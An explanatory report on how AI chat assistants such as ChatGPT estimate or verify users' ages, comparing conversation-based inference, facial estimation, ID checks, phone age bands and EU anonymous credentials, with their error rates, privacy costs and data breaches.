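OpenAI has little information for estimating the age of people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Most of the signals it uses describe an account, and a logged-out visitor has no stated age or account history. A method like Zhang and colleagues' could still work because it needs only the conversation, but a short visit offers few clues, and a child can start again in a new window.

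A new account also has little history, though it may include a stated date of birth. OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when information is incomplete seems to imply that new users should start in teen mode. The institute's test suggests that they don't, or at least that stating an adult date of birth is enough to keep them out of it for a week. The system was supposed to improve on self-declaration, but it appears to rely largely on it early on.

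Shared accounts cause a different problem because OpenAI assigns one age category to each account. If a father uses an account for work and his daughter uses it for homework, either category is wrong for one of them. Verification can make this worse, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account once the father has proved his age, so prediction will not detect the daughter's use after that.

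Teachers, parents, tutors and children's authors all write about school. Checking whether evidence is about the speaker helps when a teacher mentions "my pupils", but not when a teacher pastes in a worksheet and asks for the answers, because a pupil could make the same request. Context can help in such cases. When Zhang and colleagues removed information about timing, similar past cases and some of the task rules, precision fell from 0.936 to 0.867 because the system flagged more adults. A longer history might likewise show that the person with the worksheet also asks about mortgages and staff meetings, but the company would have to examine more of that person's personal information.

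### The privacy cost of profiling every user

People tell assistants about their health, relationships and money to get answers, and they may not expect the same conversations to be used to judge their age. Whether someone is over 18 is fairly mild information, but software that can infer it from indirect remarks could also be used to infer more sensitive facts. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn of privacy risks and misuse.

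OpenAI ranks teenagers' safety above privacy, but it gives users some choices about age prediction. They can keep using ChatGPT in teen mode without verifying their age, object by email to the use of their data for age prediction, or end the prediction by verifying their age. For most adults, this is much less intrusive than having to show a passport before using ChatGPT. How intrusive it is depends partly on details that OpenAI hasn't given. OpenAI says the system may look at "general topics", and a system that receives only the label "schoolwork" gets far less information than one that processes every message in full.

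To opt out of having OpenAI analyse their habits, users have to give another company an image of their face or an identity document. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called the arrangement a "great way to force people to upload selfies". OpenAI doesn't show the verification option in the settings of accounts it already counts as adult, so an adult whom the system has classified correctly may have no way to opt out except to object by email.

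Proton argues that ChatGPT for Teens could make age prediction and verification a normal condition of using a chatbot. This is a forecast, and Proton has a commercial interest in making it because it sells a rival assistant. The worry is still reasonable, since an inference system that makes mistakes needs some form of verification to correct them.

Zhang and colleagues' selective approach might be less intrusive because it infers age only when there is a reason to. Software would still have to scan conversations to find that reason, so the main benefit is that fewer people would have their age inferred. The approach would also miss some minors whose conversations never triggered a check.

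Using voice adds recordings to the data at risk. Stewart and colleagues sent children's speech to an outside platform to reach one of their models, and the platform kept the audio files by default. Nothing in the model's responses indicated this, and the researchers found out only by inspecting the platform themselves. They then had the files deleted.

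## Estimating age from a face

ChatGPT uses facial age estimation mainly to let users appeal an earlier estimate of their age, through Persona's selfie check. The people who appeal will include adults wrongly classified as minors and teenagers trying to pass as adults. Many in both groups are probably close to 18, an age at which faces are a poor guide to whether someone is an adult.

### From selfie to decision

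The process starts with a photo or short video from a phone or webcam. Software then checks that the camera is pointing at a live person and not at a printed photo or a screen. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025), one volume of a large Australian study, lists clues such as blinking, tiny movements and the way light reflects off a face.

A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) converts an image's pixels into numbers that reflect features such as skin texture and bone structure, then uses those numbers to calculate an age, say 19.4. It learned to do this from photos of people whose ages its developers knew. The service then compares the estimate with a pass mark, the lowest estimated age it accepts as adult.

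Face recognition compares two images to find out whether they show the same person, so the system has to store something from the first image (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Age estimation needs only one photo, which the system can delete straight away. Most vendors in the Australian trial deleted photos immediately, and one, Privately, runs its software entirely on the user's device. But a minority kept face images to check accuracy, or kept numerical versions of faces that could in theory identify someone. Some logs also recorded how close a person came to the pass mark.

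### Why a small average error isn't enough

The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age, regardless of whether the estimate was too high or too low. If software estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 16, 17 and 22, its errors are one, zero and five years, so its mean absolute error is two years. Despite this low average, one of the three would pass as an adult, even with a pass mark of 21.

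The direction of the errors matters too. Software that put every 17-year-old at 15 would have the same mean absolute error, two years, as software that put them all at 19, but only the second would let them through at 18. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore consider mean absolute error unsuitable for age checks. They prefer the false positive rate, which is the share of people under the legal age whom the software places at or above the pass mark, or, for an assistant, the share of minors it misses.

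Age estimates for the same person vary from photo to photo. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran 1,991 of his portraits through six algorithms. All six tended to overestimate his age, with mean absolute errors from 3.8 to 9.7 years. The estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one portrait to the next, although the portraits were usually taken a day apart. Hair, clothing, lighting and camera noise probably explain most of this variation. A 17-year-old who can retake the selfie for an age check may therefore get a higher estimate on the second try.

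### What a buffer does

A service can set its pass mark above the legal age, and the gap is called a buffer. The table shows the effect of a buffer for two users, one exactly 17 and the other exactly 20. It makes the simplifying assumption that estimates for people of a given age form a bell curve centred on their true age, with a mean absolute error of three years (a standard deviation of about 3.8).

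| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% |
| 25 | 2% | 91% |

A pass mark of 18 makes the check nearly useless for stopping 17-year-olds. A pass mark of 25 stops almost all of them, but it also fails nine in ten 20-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age, such as an identity document. Services can also add a second, lower cut-off. In one example from the Australian trial, a service for over-18s accepts anyone who looks 21 or older, turns away anyone who looks under 15 and asks everyone in between for more evidence.

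Real algorithms do worse than the bell curve predicts. When Hanaoka and colleagues applied a pass mark of 25 to photos from immigration offices, the six algorithms passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds and between 17.1% and 46.5% of 20-year-olds. Incode's algorithm passed the smallest share of both groups and Neurotechnology's passed the largest, so some of the apparent accuracy with minors may just be a tendency to guess low.

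Older adults are much less likely to fall below the pass mark, an estimated age of 25. With every age from 18 to 71 equally represented, 8% to 12% of adults fell below it. An assistant whose adult users are mostly young would turn away a larger share of them.

### NIST's evaluation

Hanaoka and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Developers submit algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photos it keeps secret from the developers. The 2024 report used about 11 million photos from visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, immigration offices and border crossings. NIST quoted Hanaoka as seeing "room for improvement across the board". The evaluation has stayed open, and the team had updated the report 12 times by August 2025.

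Average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the latest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. It reports that in the results of 15 May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a pass mark of 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

ROC (2026), a US vendor, advertises "category-leading performance" on two of NIST's datasets. Part of this claim has independent support. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 ROC's new algorithm had the lowest mean absolute error of any entry for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. But Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the ranking changes with the ages, demographic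 groups, image resolution and pass mark that a buyer cares about. A company choosing software to separate 17-year-olds from adults should look at results for that task and ignore the overall ranking.

Results vary greatly with the person's age. At a pass mark of 25, ROC's 2024 algorithm passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds. Estimates are most accurate for the very young. On the Mexican visa photos, the best algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

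Poor photos usually make the estimates worse. NIST (2026) describes the border photos as small webcam images, often with bad lighting or a turned head. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's 2024 algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.7 years on mugshots and 5.1 years on border photos. But two of the six algorithms did slightly better on border photos than on the tidier immigration-office ones. Glasses increased the error for four of the six. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that since January 2026, NIST has also highlighted how error varies with the number of pixels between the pupils.

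None of the four photo sets consists of phone selfies taken at home. The 2024 report also left out live sessions, in which an app can prompt the user to move closer or find better light. NIST's figures are good for comparing algorithms, but OpenAI can't use them to predict how many teenagers will get through Persona's check.

### Australia's trial

The Australian trial came closer to ordinary use. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, ran it with government funding and published the results in August 2025. The volume on age estimation covers thirteen vendors and more than 27,000 facial image tests. Most of the test subjects were school students, and the rest were "mystery shoppers" who tried the systems as customers would.

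The best systems had mean absolute errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Across all systems, the figure was 2.15 years for ages 16 and 17 and 2.41 years for ages 18 to 20. Results at the age limits were much weaker. The table shows the share of tests in which the software classified the person as old enough.

| True age | Passed as 13 or over (seven vendors) | Passed as 16 or over (six vendors) |
|---|---|---|
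| 11 | 47% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

The software passed 15-year-olds as 16 in 73% of tests, though there were only 374 tests. If it had been as likely to guess too low as too high, fewer than half would have passed, so the systems must have been overestimating these teenagers' ages, as NIST's six algorithms did with Kalina. The software also did worse overall than the table suggests, because the organisers left two vendors out of the 16-and-over results for consistently poor performance.

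The organisers' conclusions are sometimes more favourable than their data. They write that 11- and 12-year-olds are "reliably rejected" by a check for age 13, but about half of the 11-year-olds and most of the 12-year-olds passed it. They also conclude that testing generally supported vendors' claims. However, their profile of IDMission lists a mean absolute error under one year, while the summary of its lab and school tests on the same page lists an error above 4.5 years.

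Yoti's record is more consistent. The company reports that its mean absolute error, averaged over a wide range of ages, fell from 3.22 years in 2019 to 2.4 in 2025. In the trial, its error was less than two years for people aged 13 to 20, although its 2024 algorithm had a larger error on all four of NIST's photo sets for people aged 18 to 24.

The organisers of the wider Australian trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, call it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit. They suggest letting people in only when the estimate is two or three years above the limit, which means that some people who are old enough will need another check. The Australian Government announced that the trial had found age assurance effective in protecting young people, which overstates how well facial estimation works without such a buffer. The organisers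 published equivalent tables for 13 and 16 but not for 18, the age that matters most for an assistant.

### Unequal errors

Age estimation fails more often for some groups than for others. Hanaoka and colleagues compared 17-year-olds by sex and region of birth, which they used as a stand-in for ethnicity. The table shows the share of each group that each 2024 algorithm passed at a pass mark of 25.

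| Algorithm | East Africa: girls / boys | East Asia: girls / boys | Eastern Europe: girls / boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | 13% / 10% | 14% / 7% | 31% / 4% |
| Incode | 11% / 2% | 5% / 1% | 7% / under 1% |
| Neurotechnology | 39% / 76% | 24% / 36% | 12% / 6% |
| ROC | 18% / 7% | 17% / 12% | 2% / 0% |
| Unissey | 17% / 20% | 26% / 26% | 19% / 4% |
| Yoti | 18% / 2% | 14% / 4% | 19% / under 1% |

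In 14 of the 18 comparisons, the algorithm passed more girls than boys. Boys born in Eastern Europe were the least likely to pass, but girls born there were the most likely to pass with Dermalog. Neurotechnology's algorithm had the largest failure, passing 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa. Several of these companies have since submitted newer versions, so the table is better evidence that such gaps can occur than of how any vendor's current product performs.

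If an assistant overestimates the ages of one group, more of that group's teenagers will get the adult version. If it underestimates them, more of the group's adults will have to show an identity document to get that version. A vendor can't fix both problems with one adjustment to the pass mark.

The Australian organisers reached a more reassuring conclusion about skin tone. The mean absolute error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 for those with the darkest. They judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a US standard for spotting discrimination in employment, because each group's error was close enough to the average. But mean absolute error doesn't show whether the software guessed too high or too low. Elsewhere, the organisers report more false positives among people with darker skin and recommend further analysis of those errors. They found no consistent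 evidence of worse results for First Nations Australians, but the tests included too few of them to settle the question.

The organisers attribute the gap partly to darker skin reflecting less light, which gives the camera less detail, and partly to training photos that over-represent light-skinned Western adults. Vendors told the organisers they were auditing their systems for fairness, adding synthetic faces and collecting photos, with consent, from under-represented communities. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against reducing the problem to skin tone, since an algorithm may also react to cheekbones, eyebrows or jaw shape.

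### Spoofing and borrowed faces

A user can try to fool the camera with a photo, a recorded video or a digitally aged face. Vendors in the Australian trial defended against this with checks for a live person. A user can also bypass the camera and feed false images straight into the software. To prevent this, vendors tied the image more closely to the device's camera. The organisers judged that fooling the systems was hard but not impossible, and noted that standards for testing attacks that bypass the camera were still in development. Protection varied between vendors. Rigr AI's basic product had no active check for a live person, so its customers had to add one, and Persona was still testing its defences against deepfakes.

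NIST's age evaluation doesn't cover spoofing, disguises or make-up, so its error rates don't account for 17-year-olds who try to look older, as those trying to get out of teen mode may well do.

The simplest way for a 15-year-old to get around age estimation is to have an older brother take the selfie. A check for a live person won't prevent this, because the brother is one. Age estimation can't detect the swap because it doesn't identify whose face is in the image, which also makes it more private than face recognition. To detect it, a service would have to store the brother's face and compare it with the face of whoever uses the account later. Without that comparison, a single swap can have a lasting effect on ChatGPT, which stops predicting a user's age once the account passes the age check.

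## Proving age with documents, device signals and anonymous credentials

Estimating age from a face can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A service that needs more certainty can ask for an identity document, accept an age band from the user's phone, or accept a digital proof from an organisation that has already checked the person's age. Document checks disclose the most personal data. An adult who wants to help a child can get around all three methods.

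### A document and a selfie

Persona's check for ChatGPT starts in the account settings, where an eligible user selects "Verify age". Persona then asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. The documents it accepts also vary, but OpenAI lists passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residency permits and employment authorisation cards as common examples. The document must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo. Users can cover the document number before taking the picture.

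If the user sends only a selfie, Persona learns what they look like and estimates an age. If the user sends a document too, Persona also learns their name and exact date of birth, and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. OpenAI says that people who can't take a selfie can use a document instead, but it doesn't explain how Persona would know the document is theirs.

OpenAI receives and stores a date of birth or an estimated age. It does not receive the selfie or the document, and Persona deletes both within seven days of the check. OpenAI's help page gives this deadline for the uploaded images but not for details that Persona may have copied from them, such as the name.

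These limits depend on OpenAI's instructions to Persona, so users have to take them on trust. *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, concerns a separate check on organisations that use OpenAI's models. It quotes general terms under which Persona may keep face scans for up to three years after a person's last contact with the company, depending on the client's instructions. The poster also found that Persona's software lets clients retrieve identity documents. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this for age checks, but the software would allow it.

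ChatGPT's age check is probably hard for most teenagers to fool without an adult's help. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, systems of this kind are moderately resistant to fake cards and masks. They are much weaker against someone who bypasses the camera and feeds in a video. The main defence is for the device to certify that the video came from its own camera. This doesn't work on websites, and ChatGPT users can verify their age on the web. OpenAI's help page gives no failure rate.

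### An age band from the phone

From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will require operating system providers to give apps the approximate age of a device's user. The law applies to companies such as Apple and Google, whose systems run most phones.

When a mother sets up a phone for her 14-year-old son, the operating system has to ask her for the user's birth date, age or both, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. The company behind the operating system then knows the boy's age, and its software converts the answer into one of four bands. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) lists these as under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and 18 or over.

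When the boy downloads and opens an assistant's app, its developer must request his age band, according to the bill text on GovBuddy. The developer learns that the user is between 13 and 16, but the signal contains no name or birth date. The operating system's maker learns little new, since it usually runs the app store too.

These age bands suit an assistant better than a simple check for 18, because ChatGPT could use them to turn away an 11-year-old and put a 14-year-old in teen mode.

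No one checks the mother's answer. The law doesn't require an identity document or a face scan, as the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* points out, so the method is still self-declaration. A parent setting up a phone does have less reason to lie than a child trying to get past a sign-up form. But some parents will enter an adult's age to avoid restrictions, and some children will set up their own phones or inherit one from an adult.

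LexBlog describes the signal as tamper-resistant, but this only protects it on its way to the app and doesn't correct a false age. LexBlog also calls the signal the authoritative indicator of age for developers complying with California law, so a mistake at setup could affect every app on the phone.

Shared devices and websites also cause problems. California has already amended the law through a second bill, AB 1856, partly because streaming services raised the problem of family accounts. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in May 2026. That version applied the duties only to a device's primary user, so a child who borrowed a parent's phone would presumably look like an adult. It also added limits on data collection and a parallel signal for browsers, but only for websites that other laws already required to verify ages, which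 might not have included an assistant's website. The Senate made further changes before the governor signed the bill on 10 September 2026, the date given in GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026).

OpenAI suggested in its European blueprint that companies might rely on operating systems and app stores to establish users' ages where possible. This would benefit OpenAI, which would have less evidence to collect. It could also benefit users if an age band supplied by the phone replaced some of the profiling of their chats.

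### The European Union's app

An anonymous credential is a digital proof that its holder is over a given age, designed to reveal nothing else. The European Union's age-verification app uses one. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* lists France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as piloting the system in 2026. The Commission has recommended that every member country introduce age verification by the end of the year. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention anonymous credentials, so the example below uses a hypothetical assistant that accepts them.

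The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes how the system works and what could go wrong. A user installs the app and proves their age to an issuer, an organisation on an official EU list. They can do this with a national electronic ID, or by scanning the chip in a passport or identity card and letting software compare their face with the document's photo. The issuer learns who the person is, but not which services they plan to use.

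The issuer then sends the phone about 30 digitally signed proofs, which last for up to three months. Each contains only the statement that the holder is over 18. The app doesn't store the user's name or date of birth, and the issuer is supposed to keep no permanent record of the proofs.

When the assistant requests proof of age, the app shows the user the website's name and the request. The user approves it with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The assistant can check that an approved issuer signed the proof, and it doesn't need to contact the issuer to do so. The assistant receives confirmation that the user is over 18, and the issuer doesn't find out that the user visited an assistant.

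The Commission publishes this software as a model for countries to adapt, and some parts aren't ready for public use. For example, the sample passport check runs entirely on the phone, so the phone's owner could manipulate it. Countries have to replace it with a stronger check before launch.

### Proving something without showing it

Selective disclosure means showing one part of a signed record and hiding the rest. Suppose Maya has a digital identity card with three entries: her name, her date of birth and "over 18: yes". The issuer combines each entry with a different random number and scrambles the result into a short code that no one can turn back into the entry. The issuer signs the list of three codes.

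Maya sends a website the signed list, the entry "over 18: yes" and that entry's random number. The website scrambles the entry and the number together and gets the third code on the list, which proves that the issuer approved the entry. It can't read the entries behind the other two codes, and it can't test guesses at her name without that entry's random number.

The EU proof contains only the age statement, so less information needs to be hidden. In both designs, though, Maya's signature is the same string of characters every time she shows it, so two websites could compare records and discover that they had the same visitor. If one of them was a shop that knew her name, the other would then learn it too.

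A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by convincing someone that a person holds a secret without showing them the secret. Schnorr's protocol, a standard textbook method, works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Maya's secret number is 7. Her public number is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. She proves that she knows the secret in four steps:

1. Maya picks a random number, 5. She divides 2⁵ (32) by 23 and sends the website the remainder, 9.
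2. The website picks a random challenge, 3, and sends it to her.
3. Maya multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number: 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. She divides this by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. (She uses 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps in this system.)
4. The website calculates 2⁴, which is 16. It also calculates 9 × 13³, which is 19,773, and divides that by 23. The remainder is 16 again, so Maya passes.

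The two results always match if Maya knows the secret. An impostor could prepare for one of the 11 possible challenges but would fail the other ten. The website never sees the 7, and Maya's random 5 hides it in her answer. With such small numbers, the website could find the secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

If Maya picks 9 as her random number next time, she sends 6 and then, for the same challenge, 8. The messages are different, but her public number, 13, would still identify her. The EU's method removes that identifier too. Maya's secret is the signed proof itself, and her phone shows that she has a proof of being over 18 with a valid signature from an approved issuer, as millions of other adults could.

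### What unlinkability protects

Unlinkability means no one can connect separate uses of a credential to the same person. Zero-knowledge proofs provide it even if websites compare records or a website and an issuer work together.

The Commission's earlier specifications only recommended these proofs. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticised that choice. In August 2026, the Commission made the proofs the standard method, which resolves much of this objection. But phones that can't produce them may still send an ordinary signed proof, and websites must accept it.

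The app uses each ordinary proof only once, so websites can't match two copies. Websites can still see which issuer signed the proof, which usually reveals the user's country. An issuer that secretly kept copies could also help a website identify someone. The Commission considers this a small risk because it would take deliberate wrongdoing by a regulated organisation.

Unlinkability benefits users of an assistant less than people who visit a website anonymously. OpenAI can already connect a logged-in user's visits through the account, and the conversations may reveal a lot about them. An anonymous proof of age would still avoid adding a legal name or passport photo to that information.

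Some technical critics doubt that zero-knowledge proofs are ready for proving age. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi call many of the proposed systems fragile in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, which describes research at the browser company Brave. The EU has chosen a single published scheme that went through three outside reviews in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems the reviewers found. This is decent evidence that the cryptography works, though new flaws could still turn up.

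Celi and her co-authors also warn that relying on central authorities creates new points of control. Better cryptography wouldn't remove them, because governments would still decide who can issue proofs. Any website can request a proof, since the Commission chose not to make websites register. More websites may also do so because the proofs reveal so little about users. EFF opposes most age-verification laws and rejects the idea that zero-knowledge proofs are a "silver bullet" for them.

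### Copied, cancelled and lent proofs

To stop people from sharing copies, the issuer ties each EU proof of age to a secret key on one phone, a technique called device binding. Many phones have a secure chip that makes such keys very hard to extract, and the app must use the chip where there is one. The Commission also allows older phones without the chip, because excluding their owners seemed worse than the risk of copying.

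The EU system has no standard way to revoke an individual proof of age before it expires, though countries can add one. This is less serious for age than for a driving licence, because someone who is over 18 can't later become a minor. The main reason to revoke a proof of age is theft or fraud. If criminals stole an issuer's signing key, they could make proofs for anyone, and the Commission accepts that forgeries might circulate for up to three months. A revocation list would help, but it could weaken privacy if it gave each proof a recognisable number.

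None of this stops an adult from lending a valid proof of age to a minor. A 15-year-old can open an assistant on a laptop and ask his adult brother to scan the code on the screen with his phone. When the brother enters his PIN, the assistant receives accurate confirmation that an adult approved the request, but no information about who will use the account. By default, the system checks that the phone and laptop are close together, which prevents a stranger from approving requests remotely but doesn't stop a brother in the same room.

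The brother can also use his own identity to set up the app on the 15-year-old's phone. The boy then chooses the PIN and has up to three months of proofs. In countries where people log in to their electronic ID with a code, the brother may be able to do this from another city by sharing the code.

The app would have to check the adult's face every time to prevent lending. The Commission rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy for a yes-or-no question about age. It relies on expiry dates and limits on how many sets of proofs one person can get. These make it harder to run a business lending proofs to thousands of children, but they do little to stop an adult from lending one to a younger sibling.

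Unlinkability makes lending harder to detect, because a website can't see that the same adult has approved 40 accounts. Only the issuer might notice, and only if that adult kept requesting new proofs. If OpenAI stopped predicting a user's age after one anonymous proof, as it does after a Persona check, the 15-year-old would need his brother's help for only a minute. OpenAI could ask for a new proof from time to time or keep predicting the user's age, but continued prediction would reduce the privacy that the proof was meant to protect.

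### The Discord breach and others

The best-known leak of age-check data came from Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, which disclosed the breach on 3 October 2025. Attackers may have obtained government ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The attackers also accessed names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff, and sought a ransom.

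Discord said that the attackers had compromised 5CA, a company it used for customer support. 5CA denied this (Engadget, *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*) and said the incident happened outside its systems. It added that human error may have been responsible (teiss, 2025).

According to BeyondMachines (2025), the attackers claimed they used a support agent's account and took 2.1 million identity documents. Discord rejected that figure as part of an extortion attempt. The attackers' story and 5CA's denial could both be true if someone tricked an agent into revealing a password, but no public evidence settles the matter.

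The leak apparently didn't come from Discord's normal age checks. Allen (2025) wrote in *Discord Security Incident* that k-ID, which handled those checks, had not been breached and never stored identity documents. Allen isn't neutral, because he runs the certification scheme that had approved k-ID, but Discord's account also points to customer support as the source.

The Independent reports that Discord's website had told users it deleted images of their documents. People who appealed sent their images to customer support, where some of the images remained. Biometric Update calls this a clear case of keeping data too long, since no age-assurance law requires companies to store ID images.

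ChatGPT could have the same weak point. Someone who fails Persona's check might email a passport photo to OpenAI's support staff, and Persona's seven-day deadline wouldn't cover that copy. Discord has since run a small test with Persona that allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

A much larger breach in 2026 involved checks that people mostly went through in person. IDScan, a Louisiana company, scans driving licences for car-hire firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. The hackers had access to its systems from at least 1 April to 2 September. They claimed to have far more records, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found a criminal website offering 153 million licence scans.

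The site's author, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there with a timestamp from June 2025, when he rented a car. If IDScan is right that the hackers got in the following April, the company had kept his scan for at least nine months. A seven-day limit on keeping scans would have protected him, but not people who showed their licences while the hackers had access, because the hackers could copy new scans as they arrived. Krebs saw the number of licences for sale rise by nearly 400,000 in one day.

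An assistant that accepts anonymous credentials holds no identity documents that could be stolen, but the credential's issuer still has to see one. Governments also lose identity data. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* includes a 2026 breach at the French agency that issues identity documents, which affected 11.7 million people. The agency would hold those records even if no one checked ages online, but each company that collects its own copies of identity documents creates another target for attackers.

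### Adults who can't or won't prove their age

EDRi argues that the EU app will exclude adults without identity documents or a suitable phone, and anyone who refuses a face scan. Users with a national electronic ID may be able to avoid the scan. EFF is particularly worried about refugees and homeless people, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*.

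Persona may exclude fewer people in countries where it accepts a selfie alone. It also accepts residency permits in some places, which helps migrants who have one. None of these organisations gives a reliable figure for how many adults could not prove their age to an assistant.

Other adults could prove their age but would rather not. The security researcher Larry Baldwin told Krebs that leaked licences are especially dangerous for people fleeing domestic violence, who can't easily change their faces. They have a good reason not to upload an ID, and may also want frank advice from an assistant. ChatGPT would still let them use teen mode, so how much they lose depends on how well that mode answers questions about abuse.

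It is hard to tell how many adults the checks deter. OpenAI could count the people who ignore its request to verify their age, but many of them may be teenagers it has correctly classified as minors. The IDScan breach has probably made some adults more reluctant to verify their age, though there seems to be no study of its effect on assistant users.

### The methods compared

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the voice tests used children under 12, while the face tests used 17-year-olds.

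| Method | Accuracy | Data exposed | Who holds it | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Fails if the user lies | Age or birth date | The assistant's maker | Almost no one |
| Age inference | ChatGPT reportedly took about 12% of minors for adults at one point | Habits and topics of conversation | The assistant's maker | Adults who use it as a teenager might |
| Voice estimation | General-purpose models put 2.5% to 42.5% of children over 13 | A voice recording | The assistant's maker or a supplier | People who can't or don't want to speak |
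| Face estimation | Six algorithms passed 4.7% to 35.3% of 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25 | A photo or video of the face | A vendor, or no one if the software runs on the user's device | Adults who look young, and people without a camera |
| Document and selfie | Strong if the document is genuine and the face matches; no failure rate for ChatGPT's check | Name, birth date, face and document | For ChatGPT, Persona holds the images for up to seven days and OpenAI keeps the birth date or estimated age | People without an accepted document |
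| Age band from a phone | Depends on what someone entered at setup | Age or birth date to the operating system's maker, and a band to the assistant | Both companies | People whose device or browser sends no signal |
| Anonymous credential | Strong if the issuer checks properly, but an adult can lend it | Identity details to the issuer, and "over 18" to the assistant | The issuer, briefly | People without an accepted ID or a suitable phone |

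An assistant's maker can combine these methods. An age band from the phone could place most users without any document, and adults placed in the wrong band could appeal with an anonymous credential. Only people who couldn't use a credential would need to send Persona a selfie or passport. This would expose much less data than asking everyone for ID, but it would miss a child whose phone has an adult's birth date. To find that child, the maker would still have to look for signs of age in the conversations.

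## Choosing the cut-off and handling mistakes

Signs of age in a conversation rarely prove how old a user is. A typical prediction system turns them into a score, such as a 30% chance that the user is under 18, and the company chooses the cut-off score at which an account goes into teen mode. A low cut-off catches more minors but also puts more adults in teen mode, and a high one does the opposite. Setting a buffer on a face check involves the same trade-off.

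### Counting both mistakes

The detection rate, s, is the share of minors whom the system treats as minors (Zhang and colleagues call it recall). The false-positive rate, f, is the share of adults whom it treats as minors. In NIST's face tests, a "false positive" is instead a minor who passes as an adult.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to minors. It depends on both rates and on π, the share of all users who are minors:

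precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that belong to minors and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that belong to adults and are flagged by mistake.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its system has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
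| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 (missed minors) |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 (misplaced adults) | 855,000 |

Precision is 90,000 out of 135,000, or 67%. The system is right about 95% of adults, but there are nine adults for every minor, so a third of the people in teen mode are adults.

The two error rates are invented, but 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of ChatGPT users who are under 18. ChatGPT reportedly has a billion or more users, about 100 million of them under 18. At that scale, each percentage point in the false-positive rate would mean about nine million adults treated as minors.

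### Why precision falls when minors are rare

Zhang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.936 on a test in which half of the speakers were minors. If only 10% of users were minors, the same detection rate (90.4%) and false-positive rate (about 6.2%) would give a precision of about 62%, because there would be nine adults for every minor and therefore more false positives for each minor correctly detected.

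The share of minors among the accounts that OpenAI's prediction system has to classify may be even lower, because the system only has to find minors who didn't state their real age. Suppose that half of the 100,000 minors in the illustration did state it. The system then has to find the other 50,000 among 950,000 accounts. At the same rates, it correctly flags 45,000 minors and wrongly flags 45,000 adults, so its precision is 50%. The share of adults among flagged accounts rises as more teenagers give their real age.

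Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of their system with parts removed, which gives a rough idea of how many more adults are misclassified as minors when a system catches more minors. The table applies each version's error rates to the illustrative million accounts.

| Version | Missed minors | Misplaced adults | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9,600 | 55,700 | 62% |
| Without context such as timing and similar past cases | 7,700 | 127,300 | 42% |
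| Without the rule that it must quote its evidence | 13,900 | 46,500 | 65% |
| The same language model, asked directly | 11,800 | 160,800 | 35% |

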